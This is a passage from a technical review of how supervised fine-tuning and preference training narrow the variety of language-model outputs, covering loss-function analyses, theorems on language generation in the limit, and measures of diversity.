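SFT's average loss on a prompt is H(q) + D(q‖p), where q is the distribution of the example answers and p is the model's. Training can change only the second term, which is lowest when p matches q. If the dataset has only one answer to a prompt, q puts all its probability on that answer, and the loss is lowest when p does too. For example, if the only answer to "Name a prime number below ten" is 3, the model with the lowest possible loss never outputs 2, 5 or 7.

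*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of one training step on the logits. The example answer's logit rises in proportion to 1 − p(y\*), and each other answer's logit falls in proportion to its own probability. In the prime-number example, a step towards 3 raises its logit by 0.875 units, lowers that of 7 by 0.5, and lowers those of 2, 5 and 9 by 0.125 each. The logit of 5, a correct answer, falls as much as that of 9, a wrong one, because the loss contains no information about answers outside the dataset. Training keeps lowering the logits of the alternatives for as long as they have any probability.

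Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, since developers go through the data only a few times. Generalisation reduces the narrowing further. Suppose a dataset contains 100 slightly different requests for a prime below ten, and each of the four primes is the answer to 25 of them. A network that memorised the dataset would give one fixed answer to each wording, but one that treats the wordings alike gets its lowest loss by giving each prime a probability of 25%. Training on one answer per prompt can therefore teach variety, provided similar prompts have different answers and the network doesn't memorise which answer goes with which wording.

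*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of a model's outputs with that of the target data, whereas most studies compare it with the base model's. Depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be more or less varied than the target data, and SFT can bring them closer to it in either case. By this standard, a model that becomes less varied than its base model may have learned its data well.

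### Losses that leave room for other answers

Li and colleagues proposed an alternative loss called game-theoretic entropy maximisation (GEM). They started from a simple rule that takes probability only from the model's most likely answer and stops once that answer is the example answer. In practice they used a smoother version, which computes each step from a copy of the model's distribution sharpened at a temperature T of 0.7. In the prime-number example, the copy gives 7 a probability of 64% and each other answer 9%, so a step towards 3 takes more from 7 and less from 5 than ordinary SFT does. The steps also shrink sooner. When the example answer has 90% and a single alternative has 10%, the push is 0.04, compared with 0.1 in ordinary SFT.

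Li and colleagues proved that the optimum under GEM is the data distribution raised to the power T and rescaled. With T = 0.7, a 90:10 split in the data becomes about 82:18. Their proof assumes that every answer has positive probability in the data. When a prompt has only one example answer, the GEM loss with the same T keeps falling until that answer has all the probability. GEM therefore slows this collapse but does not remove it from the objective, and its benefits depend on limited training and on generalisation between prompts.

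Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) proved in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that GEM is equivalent to ordinary SFT on the sharpened copy. If training reached the optimum, sampling from a GEM model would be the same as sampling from an ordinary SFT model at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. They point out that SFT makes too few updates to reach the optimum, so the two methods produce different models in practice.

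Li and colleagues tested GEM by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from other models, including GPT-4. The entropy of its output was 0.42 after ordinary SFT and 0.76 after GEM. Adding weight decay or noise in the input embeddings, two common precautions against overfitting, to ordinary SFT left the entropy almost unchanged (0.41 and 0.43, respectively). On a set of programming problems, both methods succeeded about 33% of the time with one attempt, but GEM solved 82.5% of the problems within 100 attempts and ordinary SFT solved 75.5%. The average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with ordinary SFT.

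Klypa and Cherednichenko's May 2026 comparison covers more models and losses. They trained six models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers. One loss, focal loss, gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. Their own method, TOFU, applies the same weighting to GEM. They measured variety by the overlap in words and phrases between answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100, and had a language model grade quality from 0 to 5. The table averages their results for the three models that had only been pretrained, Mistral-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Pythia-12B.

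| Training | Overlap, short stories | Quality, short stories | Overlap, small prompts | Quality, small prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.0 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.6 | 4.4 | 41.8 | 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.5 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| TOFU | 11.8 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 3.9 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Ordinary SFT roughly doubled the overlap between stories and more than tripled it on the small prompts. TOFU undid most of the increase but slightly reduced quality. The last row, for an earlier method designed to trade quality against variety, shows a weakness of the measure, since bad text can have very little overlap. However, the losses other than λ-PR ranked in much the same order on NoveltyBench, which counts answers as different only if their meanings differ. Among the other three models, the one exception to the main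 trend was Qwen-3-8B, which had already had other fine-tuning. The overlap between its stories fell slightly after SFT, from 24.9 to 22.3.

TOFU also helped on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. For all three models tested, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in repeated attempts by 5 to 8 points over ordinary SFT, though the average success rate per attempt fell slightly.

Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that the loss of variety is inherent in the standard SFT pipeline. Their results support this for the usual combination of likelihood training and instruction data, but changing only the loss function removed much of the narrowing. The data may account for some of the remaining narrowing, particularly when the example answers come from models that have already lost variety.

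### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

RLHF usually turns comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer A to B with probability exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]. If a share s of raters prefer A, the learned gap in reward is therefore log[s/(1 − s)]. For a 60% majority, this is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The optimum under a KL penalty, the tilted distribution, multiplies the reference model's odds by the exponential of this gap divided by β:

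π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × [s / (1 − s)]^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability, A ends up with 98%. The table shows A's share for other majorities, again with equal reference probabilities.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.1 | A's share, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
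| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave this analysis and noted that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. DPO has the same optimum. The reward model in these calculations is perfectly accurate, so collecting more comparisons would not reduce the narrowing.

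Whether the magnification is a fault depends on why raters disagree. A 60:40 split can mean that everybody is nearly indifferent, in which case always giving A does little harm. It can also mean that two groups have firm and opposite tastes, in which case 40% of people almost never get the answer they want. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same reward gap in both cases. If the disagreement is mostly error, magnifying the majority preference works like a majority vote and improves the answers. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own training data, where raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably in large part because of random noise.

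### Aiming at the raters' own split

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, wanted a model to give answer A 60% of the time when 60% of raters prefer it, at least on questions without a single right answer. They showed that at β = 1, where the exponent no longer magnifies the majority, the reference model still distorts the result. If the reference model gives A nine times the probability of B, training raises A's share to 93% instead of 60%. If it gives B nine times the probability of A, A's share is only 14%. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the reference model gives one answer almost no probability, and training keeps it near zero whatever raters prefer.

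In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one of two sampled responses nearly all of their combined probability. A likely reason is that the responses differ in length, since each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. The finding is therefore weak evidence that models ignore minority opinions. An opinion can be worded in countless ways, and its share is the total probability of all of them, which comparing two particular texts doesn't measure.

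To remove the reference model's influence, Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, making the objective Σ π(y) R(y) + H(π). The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(R(y)), which reproduces the 60:40 split exactly. They also proved that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, no other penalty of the kind they considered has this property.

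The plain version produced unreadable text on OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, roughly the number of options the model is choosing between at each token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the huge number of meaningless texts was to blame. There are vastly more than 999 ways to write a bad answer, but even 999 can outweigh a good one. If the good answer beats each of them in 90% of comparisons, it has nine times the weight of each bad one, but its share of the total weight is only 9/(9 + 999), or less than 1%.

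Their working version keeps the entropy bonus only for texts that the reference model finds reasonably likely, and applies a KL penalty to the rest. They used KL divergence to measure the mismatch between the trained model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preferences. The mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so much of it remained. The reported entropy for Llama-2-7B also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79. We can't tell from this whether whole responses became more varied, because the entropy appears to be an average per token and responses grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

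Slocum and colleagues kept the reference model but separated two jobs that β does in the standard objective. The KL penalty is equal to a bonus for the policy's entropy plus a penalty for writing text that the reference model finds unlikely, both weighted by β. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the entropy bonus its own weight w. The optimum becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/w) × exp(R(y)/w)

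With w = β, this is the standard optimum. With w = 1, equal reference probabilities again lead to a 60:40 split, and if β is 0.1, a 100:1 ratio in the reference model shrinks to about 1.6:1. Setting w = 1 and β = 0 gives the plain objective of Xiao and colleagues.

Raising w acts like raising the temperature on whole texts. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature affects one token at a time, so small chances of a nonsensical token accumulate over a long answer. In one test, a DPO model asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor kept writing about a "Dr. Amelia". Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 produced other names but also strings of gibberish. Soft preference learning varied the names with much less damage to the text.

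Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft preference learning gave the better trade-off for all nine pairings of these measures. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, it beat DPO by 10% on hard problems when each model had 128 attempts per problem, but ordinary DPO was better on easy and medium problems. Quality began to fall at high values of w, and the best results came from settings between β and 1, so matching the raters' split exactly was possible in theory but not the best choice in these experiments.

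### A preference for familiar text

Majority magnification requires a difference in reward. When two answers are equally good, the tilted distribution keeps the reference model's ratio between them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that raters upset this balance because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They modelled the learned reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being likely under the base model:

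R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

They call α the weight of "typicality bias". Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, training now raises the reference distribution to a power greater than one. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5, which turns a 60:40 split into 88:12. Gai and colleagues' differential smoothing method adds a term of the same form with the opposite sign.

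To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token was more likely to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of these, UltraFeedback, so the pattern is not limited to human raters.

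These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, which uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average per token, as the regression assumes, the power for answers of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). With α = 0.57, β = 0.1 and 200 tokens, that is about 1.03, and a 60:40 split barely changes. The measured bias could have a large effect on one-word answers but would sharpen the distribution over long texts much less than the formula suggests. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, since the more typical one may have been clearer or better organised.

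In another of their experiments, preference data can explain only part of the narrowing. They tested Tulu-3, a family of models with published versions from each stage of training, on a poem-writing task. The diversity score was 45.4% for the 70-billion-parameter base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The model therefore lost more than half of its diversity before it was trained on any preference comparisons.

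### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which they call verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. The researchers reason that even if a collapsed model gives only its most likely response, the most likely response to this request is a list of different jokes. If the stated probabilities are accurate, they can reproduce the base model's distribution.

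With the new prompt, the diversity score of the DPO version of Tulu-3 rose from 10.8% to about 30%, or from less than a quarter of the base model's variety to two-thirds. Across the commercial and open models in the creative-writing tests, diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the lost-ability claim, because changing the prompt restored much of the variety without retraining.

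It is less clear that the probabilities matter. Human raters scored how different pairs of outputs were, on a scale from 1 to 4, for three kinds of request.

| Task | One answer | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all the gain, while for poems and stories, asking for probabilities too seems to have helped. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them within 100 answers when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when asked for probabilities too. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

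When writing a list, the model can also take account of the answers it has already given, which it can't do across separate requests. Varied lists therefore show that the model can still produce many different answers, but a user who asks for one story at a time will keep getting the usual one.

### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (May 2026), Hamilton and Mimno looked for the origin of one such usual story. They gave each of four models (OLMo 7B Thinking, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. These were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place, the lighthouse, which appeared in 51.2% of the stories.

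The models' stories were more alike in setting than in names. Gemini used "Elias" about 10,800 times per million words, while Claude used it nine times per million. GPT-5.4-Mini favoured "Mara", and OLMo favoured "Elara". Across all four models, "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo 3's public training data. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining text, even in fiction. The data for later training contained 78,958 stories, and 3,053 of them had at least one of the words. The table shows how common such stories were at each stage.

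| Stage | Stories | With at least one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The words are most concentrated in the DPO and reinforcement learning data, and the study's abstract emphasises the preference data, but about two-thirds of the stories are in the SFT data. No stage comes close to 88%, and Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain the models' tendency. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and so favours the safest remaining material.

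Majority magnification could produce a jump of this size. Suppose a model wrote lighthouse stories 3% of the time after SFT, matching their share of the SFT data. Raising that to 88% multiplies the odds by about 240. At β = 0.1, the optimal model would reach 88% if raters preferred lighthouse stories to others in only 63% of comparisons. Whether they did is unknown, because Hamilton and Mimno counted lighthouse stories only among the accepted answers in the preference pairs. Counting them among the rejected answers too would show whether they won more often than they lost.

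## Theorems that set accuracy against breadth in language generation

Example answers show a model only what is acceptable. Since 2024, computer scientists have proved theorems about learning from valid examples alone, and some seem to prove that a model can become fully accurate only by becoming narrower. Whether these theorems apply to fine-tuning depends on what they assume the learner knows.

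### Generating from an unknown language

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) treat a language as an infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. They define a game in which an adversary and a generator both know a countable list of candidate languages (one that can be numbered first, second, third and so on). The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a string that the adversary hasn't revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether that string belongs to the target. The generator succeeds if, from some step onwards, all its outputs belong to the target.

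In Mark Gold's 1967 version of the game, the learner had to name the target language. Gold proved that this is impossible even for some simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid strings is possible for every countable list of languages.

Their method tracks which candidates are consistent, meaning that they contain every string revealed so far. A consistent candidate is "critical" if it is also a subset of every consistent candidate before it in the list, so the critical candidates form a chain in which each contains the next. The target becomes critical at some step and remains so, because only finitely many candidates come before it, and the adversary eventually rules out each one that doesn't contain the whole target by revealing a string it lacks.

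At step t, the generator outputs a new string from the last critical candidate among the first t. Once the target is in the chain and among those t candidates, the last critical candidate is either the target or a subset of it, so every output is valid. But the generator cannot identify which candidate in the chain is the target. To keep its outputs valid, it must keep moving to the smallest set available, so its outputs can come from a shrinking fraction of the target.

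### An example with powers of ten

Suppose one candidate, the full language, contains every positive whole number. For each n there is also a smaller candidate, Lₙ, which contains the numbers from 1 to n and all powers of ten. For example, L₅₀ contains 1 to 50, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on.

A generator that outputs only new powers of ten never makes an error, because every candidate language contains them. But if the target is the full language, it covers almost nothing, since only seven of the first million numbers are powers of ten. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses powers of ten to illustrate valid but narrow output, along with an English equivalent in which a generator calls itself good, then very good, then very very good, and so on without end.

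Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can do the same. Suppose the list starts with the full language, followed by L₁, L₂ and so on, and the adversary reveals 1, 10, 2, 100, 3, 1000 and so on. After the first step, the method outputs only powers of ten, even though the target is the full language.

Trying to cover more of the target language risks error. After the adversary has revealed 1 to 50 and a few larger powers of ten, the target could be L₅₀ or the full language. A generator that can output 51 will make an error if the target is L₅₀, but one that can't will miss a valid string if the target is the full language. Further powers of ten don't show which language is the target.

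The adversary can exploit this uncertainty indefinitely. It reveals 1 and then only powers of ten, as if the target were L₁. Since L₁ may be the target, a generator that eventually stops making errors must at some point confine itself to L₁. The adversary then reveals 2 and returns to powers of ten until the generator confines itself to L₂, and so on. The adversary eventually reveals every number, so the target is the full language, yet at infinitely many steps the generator could produce only powers of ten and a few small numbers.

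### The impossibility theorem

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, turned this conflict into a general theorem. In their main setting, the examples are drawn at random from a distribution whose support is exactly the target, and a trained generator is also a distribution over strings. A training method is consistent if the probability that the generator's support contains only unseen strings of the target approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. It has breadth if the probability that the support contains all such strings approaches 1.

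The theorem shows that no method in a large class can have both properties for a collection of languages whose members a learner cannot identify from valid examples. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections these are. Identification is possible only if every language in the collection has a finite "tell-tale" set of its strings, such that no language in the collection containing the whole set is a proper subset of that language. The full language in the powers-of-ten example has no tell-tale set, because if the largest number in a proposed set is n, then Lₙ contains the whole set and is a proper subset of the full language.

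The class includes every method for which a computer can decide whether the trained generator could ever produce a given string. Any model that generates one token at a time qualifies, because a program can check whether each token in the string had a positive probability.

The proof is by contradiction. If a generator's support matched the unseen part of the target, a learner could test any unseen string by checking whether the generator could produce it. If it couldn't, the string would be invalid, which valid examples alone never show. The learner could then compare these results with each candidate on more and more strings and choose the first candidate in the list that agreed. This would eventually identify the target, which is impossible for these collections. Kalavasis and colleagues also had to show that random examples make identification no easier than an adversary's examples do.

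The definitions fit real language models badly because they depend only on the support, the set of strings to which a model gives nonzero probability. For a real network, that set contains every string, so the network always has breadth and is consistent only if every string is valid. The theorem is useful for such a network only if the sampler discards unlikely tokens, as many samplers do.

*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) replaces these all-or-nothing properties with graded ones, allowing a generator to put a small probability ε on invalid strings. For what the paper calls balanced samplers, a low error rate and high breadth together imply that the generator is close to the true distribution in total variation. Measured this way, accuracy and breadth are both parts of learning the distribution well, and a model can improve at both.

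### Weaker kinds of breadth

The original theorem left open whether generators outside the class it covered could avoid its limit. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) settled this question for one collection of languages. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas then settled it for all countable collections in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024). They showed that, with no restriction on the generator, full breadth without lasting errors is possible exactly when the collection meets Angluin's condition.

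Full breadth is a strict standard because a generator fails it by missing a single valid string. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each i, the same set without i. No learner can identify every target in this collection, so full breadth is impossible. But a generator's possible outputs can be all the numbers larger than any revealed so far. Once the adversary has revealed a number larger than the missing one, if there is a missing one, the generator makes no more errors and leaves out only finitely many valid numbers.

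This property, which Kalavasis and colleagues call approximate breadth, is possible exactly when a weaker version of Angluin's condition holds. The weaker version allows a candidate that contains another candidate's tell-tale to be a proper subset of that other candidate, provided it lacks only finitely many of the other's strings. The powers-of-ten collection fails even this condition, because every Lₙ lacks infinitely many numbers. The family of regular languages, which are far simpler than human languages, also fails it. If the generator's set of possible outputs must also eventually stop changing, approximate breadth is no easier to achieve than full breadth.

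Kleinberg and Wei reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) by counting everything a generator outputs over the whole game. They put the target's strings in a fixed order and measured the fraction of the first N that the generator produces. The lower density is the smallest value that this fraction keeps returning to, or close to, as N grows. They found a method that always achieves a lower density of at least 1/8 and eventually stops making errors. They raised this bound to 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

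No deterministic method can guarantee more than 1/2, because the adversary can always reveal the next unused string and so take half of the target's strings first. This limit would hold even if the generator knew the target, so it comes from the rule against repeating revealed strings. Cai and colleagues proved that a randomised generator can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary fixes its order in advance.

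A simple strategy reaches a half in the powers-of-ten example. Whenever the adversary reveals a new number that isn't a power of ten, the generator outputs the smallest number that neither side has named. Otherwise it outputs a new power of ten. If the target is L₅₀, the adversary has fewer than 50 non-powers of ten to reveal, so the generator makes fewer than 50 errors. If the target is the full language, the generator gains a number for nearly every one the adversary takes.

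The strategy doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because its coverage builds up over an endless game in which new examples keep arriving. At a single step, the generator may still be confined to a low-density part of the target. Kleinberg and Wei proved that, on some collections, any method that chooses a candidate inside the target and generates from it must keep returning to candidates of arbitrarily low density. A deployed language model usually stays fixed between answers, so the single-step theorems apply to it more closely than the guarantee of a half.

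A generator that covers half of the highest-ranked strings might still neglect a whole topic or style. If strings are points in space, as in a text embedding, this leaves a large gap. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) requires coverage in every sufficiently large region, and shows that for some countable collections, no generator can achieve this without continuing to make errors. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) found the best possible guarantee when the strings lie along a line. It ranges from zero to a half, depending on the target and the other candidates, and one generator can achieve the best value for every target. In two or more dimensions, a generator that achieves the best value for one target may have to fall short of the best value for another.

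Many of these results now have computer-checked proofs. Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, formalised results from 30 papers on the subject, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem and the non-probabilistic core of Kalavasis and colleagues' work. These proofs leave open how well the game matches fine-tuning.

### When rare errors permit breadth

In May 2026, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues added deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*. The string at position i in the order counts towards density only if the generator outputs it by step D(i). They proved that there is a collection on which any generator that eventually stops making errors can be forced to a density of zero, however late the deadlines are.

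The powers-of-ten example shows why. The adversary reveals 1 to 50 and then only powers of ten. A generator that eventually stops making errors must give up guessing 51, 52 and so on, in case the target is L₅₀. The adversary reveals 51 only after the generator has stopped guessing these numbers and the deadlines for the first million numbers have passed. By repeating this with longer and longer waits, the adversary can make the fraction of numbers named on time arbitrarily low.

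The generator can avoid this by continuing to make rare guesses. If the target is L₅₀, the errors never stop, but their share of all outputs can shrink towards zero. Ganju and colleagues proved that a randomised method of this kind achieves a density of 1/2 on every countable collection if the deadlines grow faster than linearly in i. If they grow only linearly, even a vanishing error rate leaves the density at zero on some collections.

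They also calculated roughly how many errors are necessary. When D(i) = i², the number of errors by step t must grow at least about as fast as √t, or on the order of 1,000 errors in the first million outputs. The deadlines make these errors necessary, since without them Kleinberg and Wei's method reaches the same density with only finitely many errors.

Allowing errors does not always increase breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied uncountable collections of languages. For every error rate above zero, they found a collection that a generator can generate from at that rate but at no lower one. They also found a collection on which a generator can produce only valid output from some step onwards, with a density of zero, and on which no error rate can guarantee a higher density.

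### What the theorems imply for fine-tuning

The game has no pretrained distribution, no reward and no KL penalty. Its learner starts with a list of candidates, sees only valid strings and has to succeed against the worst possible target. The theorems therefore can't predict how much variety a model will lose in a particular fine-tuning run, or show that it must lose any.

Accuracy and breadth no longer conflict when a checker can recognise every good answer, as the filtered distribution shows. The entropy ceiling also assumes that the set of good answers is known, so it is a different limit from the one in these theorems.

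Fine-tuning may even ease the conflict, because it can supply examples of invalid strings, which the game does not provide. Gold showed that a learner can identify the target in any countable list if it sees both valid and invalid strings, correctly labelled. It only has to choose the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. In the powers-of-ten example, learning that 51 is invalid rules out the full language and every Lₙ with n above 50. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that negative feedback after pretraining could reduce errors while limiting mode collapse. But the guarantee requires every possible string to eventually receive a correct label, which is not achievable in practice. Reward models make mistakes, and a checker marks only the answers that the model samples.

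A theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues discuss, is closer to how language models are trained because it concerns probabilities. Under certain assumptions about the facts and the training data, a model's error rate is at least the fraction of facts that appear only once in the data, minus the model's miscalibration and a small term that shrinks with more data. If a fifth of the facts appear only once, a well-calibrated model will err at least about a fifth of the time. Fine-tuning could push the error rate below that level, but only by making the model less calibrated, which would not necessarily reduce the variety of its output.

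The theorems do support the narrower claim that removing every error can mean giving up valid outputs when nobody knows exactly which outputs are valid. Suppose a model can give 100 different answers to a question, 90 of them valid, and there is no way to tell which. The only way to guarantee no errors is to give none of the answers, which loses all 90 valid ones. Accepting an error rate of one in ten keeps them all. A checker that could identify the ten invalid answers would make it possible to remove only those.

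## Measured variety before and after fine-tuning

Worst-case theorems cannot predict how much variety an actual model loses, so researchers sample many answers from a model before and after fine-tuning and compare the two sets. They first have to decide what makes two answers different, and that choice can reverse the result. In one experiment on story writing, the same training more than tripled a model's variety by one measure and cut it by over 60% by another.

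### What the measures count

The simplest measures count word sequences. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Long texts score lower because common phrases recur, so researchers often use a corrected version called EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams), which divides instead by the number of different sequences that a random draw of the same size would produce. Neither version measures meaning. "The keeper lit the lamp" and "Elias kindled the lantern" share no two-word sequence, although they describe much the same event.

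Embedding measures are based on how far apart the answers lie in an embedding space, usually calculated as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. Paraphrases should lie close together, but so can opposites, such as verdicts of guilty and not guilty, which share their subject and nearly all their words. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate an effective number of different answers. For two answers with similarity s, it is the exponential of the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + s)/2. The score is 2 for unrelated answers, 1 for identical ones, and about 1.5 when s is 0.7.

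Clustering groups answers that have equivalent meanings and counts the groups, as the 2025 benchmark NoveltyBench does. The count ignores the sizes of the groups, so ten answers split nine to one score the same as ten split five to five. Nonsense also raises the count, since each piece is likely to form its own group. Measures based on natural language inference (NLI) have a similar weakness. They use a classifier to label whether one answer contradicts another or follows from it, and the answers of a model that makes many different mistakes will often contradict each other.

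Conditional entropy is the average unpredictability of an output Y when the prompt X is known:

H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) − H(X)

Directly estimating how much answers to a prompt vary takes many answers to each prompt, but most collections of human text have only one. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, avoid this problem by building one matrix of similarities between prompts and another of similarities between prompt–output pairs. They compute an entropy from the eigenvalues of each matrix, then subtract the prompt entropy from the pair entropy.

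The result differs from conditional entropy because the measure treats two similar prompts as partly the same prompt. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it gives only one continuation per prompt and its true conditional entropy is zero. By Wu and Farnia's measure, however, greedy decoding from the open model OLMo had an effective number of about 219 outputs. The measure is therefore better for comparing two sources of text on the same prompts than for judging how varied either one is.

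### Constant entropy, fewer kinds of picture

Entropy can also miss a loss of variety altogether. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied image generators that turn random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. During reinforcement learning, the model computes an average for each step, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise whose variance vₜ the developers fixed in advance. The entropy of the step is

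(d/2) log(2πe vₜ)

where d is the number of dimensions. Training changes the averages but not the noise, so neither this entropy nor its total over all the steps can change.

Tan and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.dev to score well on PickScore, a learned estimate of human preference, then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The average PickScore rose from 0.226 to 0.243, but the images became more alike. Their Vendi score, a measure of variety computed from the features of a separate image-recognition network, fell from 5.14 to 2.82. The commenter who mentioned the wedding parties in the first section had described the same possibility for text.

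Adding an ordinary entropy bonus did not improve the Vendi score, which was 2.74. Tan and colleagues then rewarded variety in the features that PickScore uses, which respond more to a picture's content than to its fine detail. With the stronger of two settings, one version of this method reached a Vendi score of 5.44 and a PickScore of 0.240. It beat the model it started from on all six measures of quality and all six of diversity. Training on reward alone produced higher quality on most measures, so some trade-off remained between the two training methods. But the comparison with the starting model shows that fine-tuning for preference can improve both the quality and the variety of a generator's output.

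### Where in training the variety goes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early systematic comparison for text. They studied versions of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summarising and following instructions. For each of 500 inputs, they sampled 16 answers at temperature 1 and measured how varied those answers were, using EAD, embedding distance and NLI diversity. They also measured variety across inputs, using one answer to each. The distinction matters because a model could always give the same answer to a given prompt and still vary across prompts, whereas the wedding-party model gave similar endings to unrelated prompts.

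The RLHF models gave much less varied answers to a single input than the SFT models did. Variety across different inputs fell less, and only on some measures. The RLHF models also did better than the SFT models on unfamiliar kinds of input, so Kirk and colleagues described a tension between generalisation and diversity.

Their comparison covers only the last step of training, since it starts from SFT models, not base models. In the instruction task, the SFT model was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so it may already have picked up some of the narrowness the study was meant to measure. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* followed a series of models through each step of a typical pipeline. It separated the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of whole outputs, and found that SFT and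 reward-based training affected the two differently.

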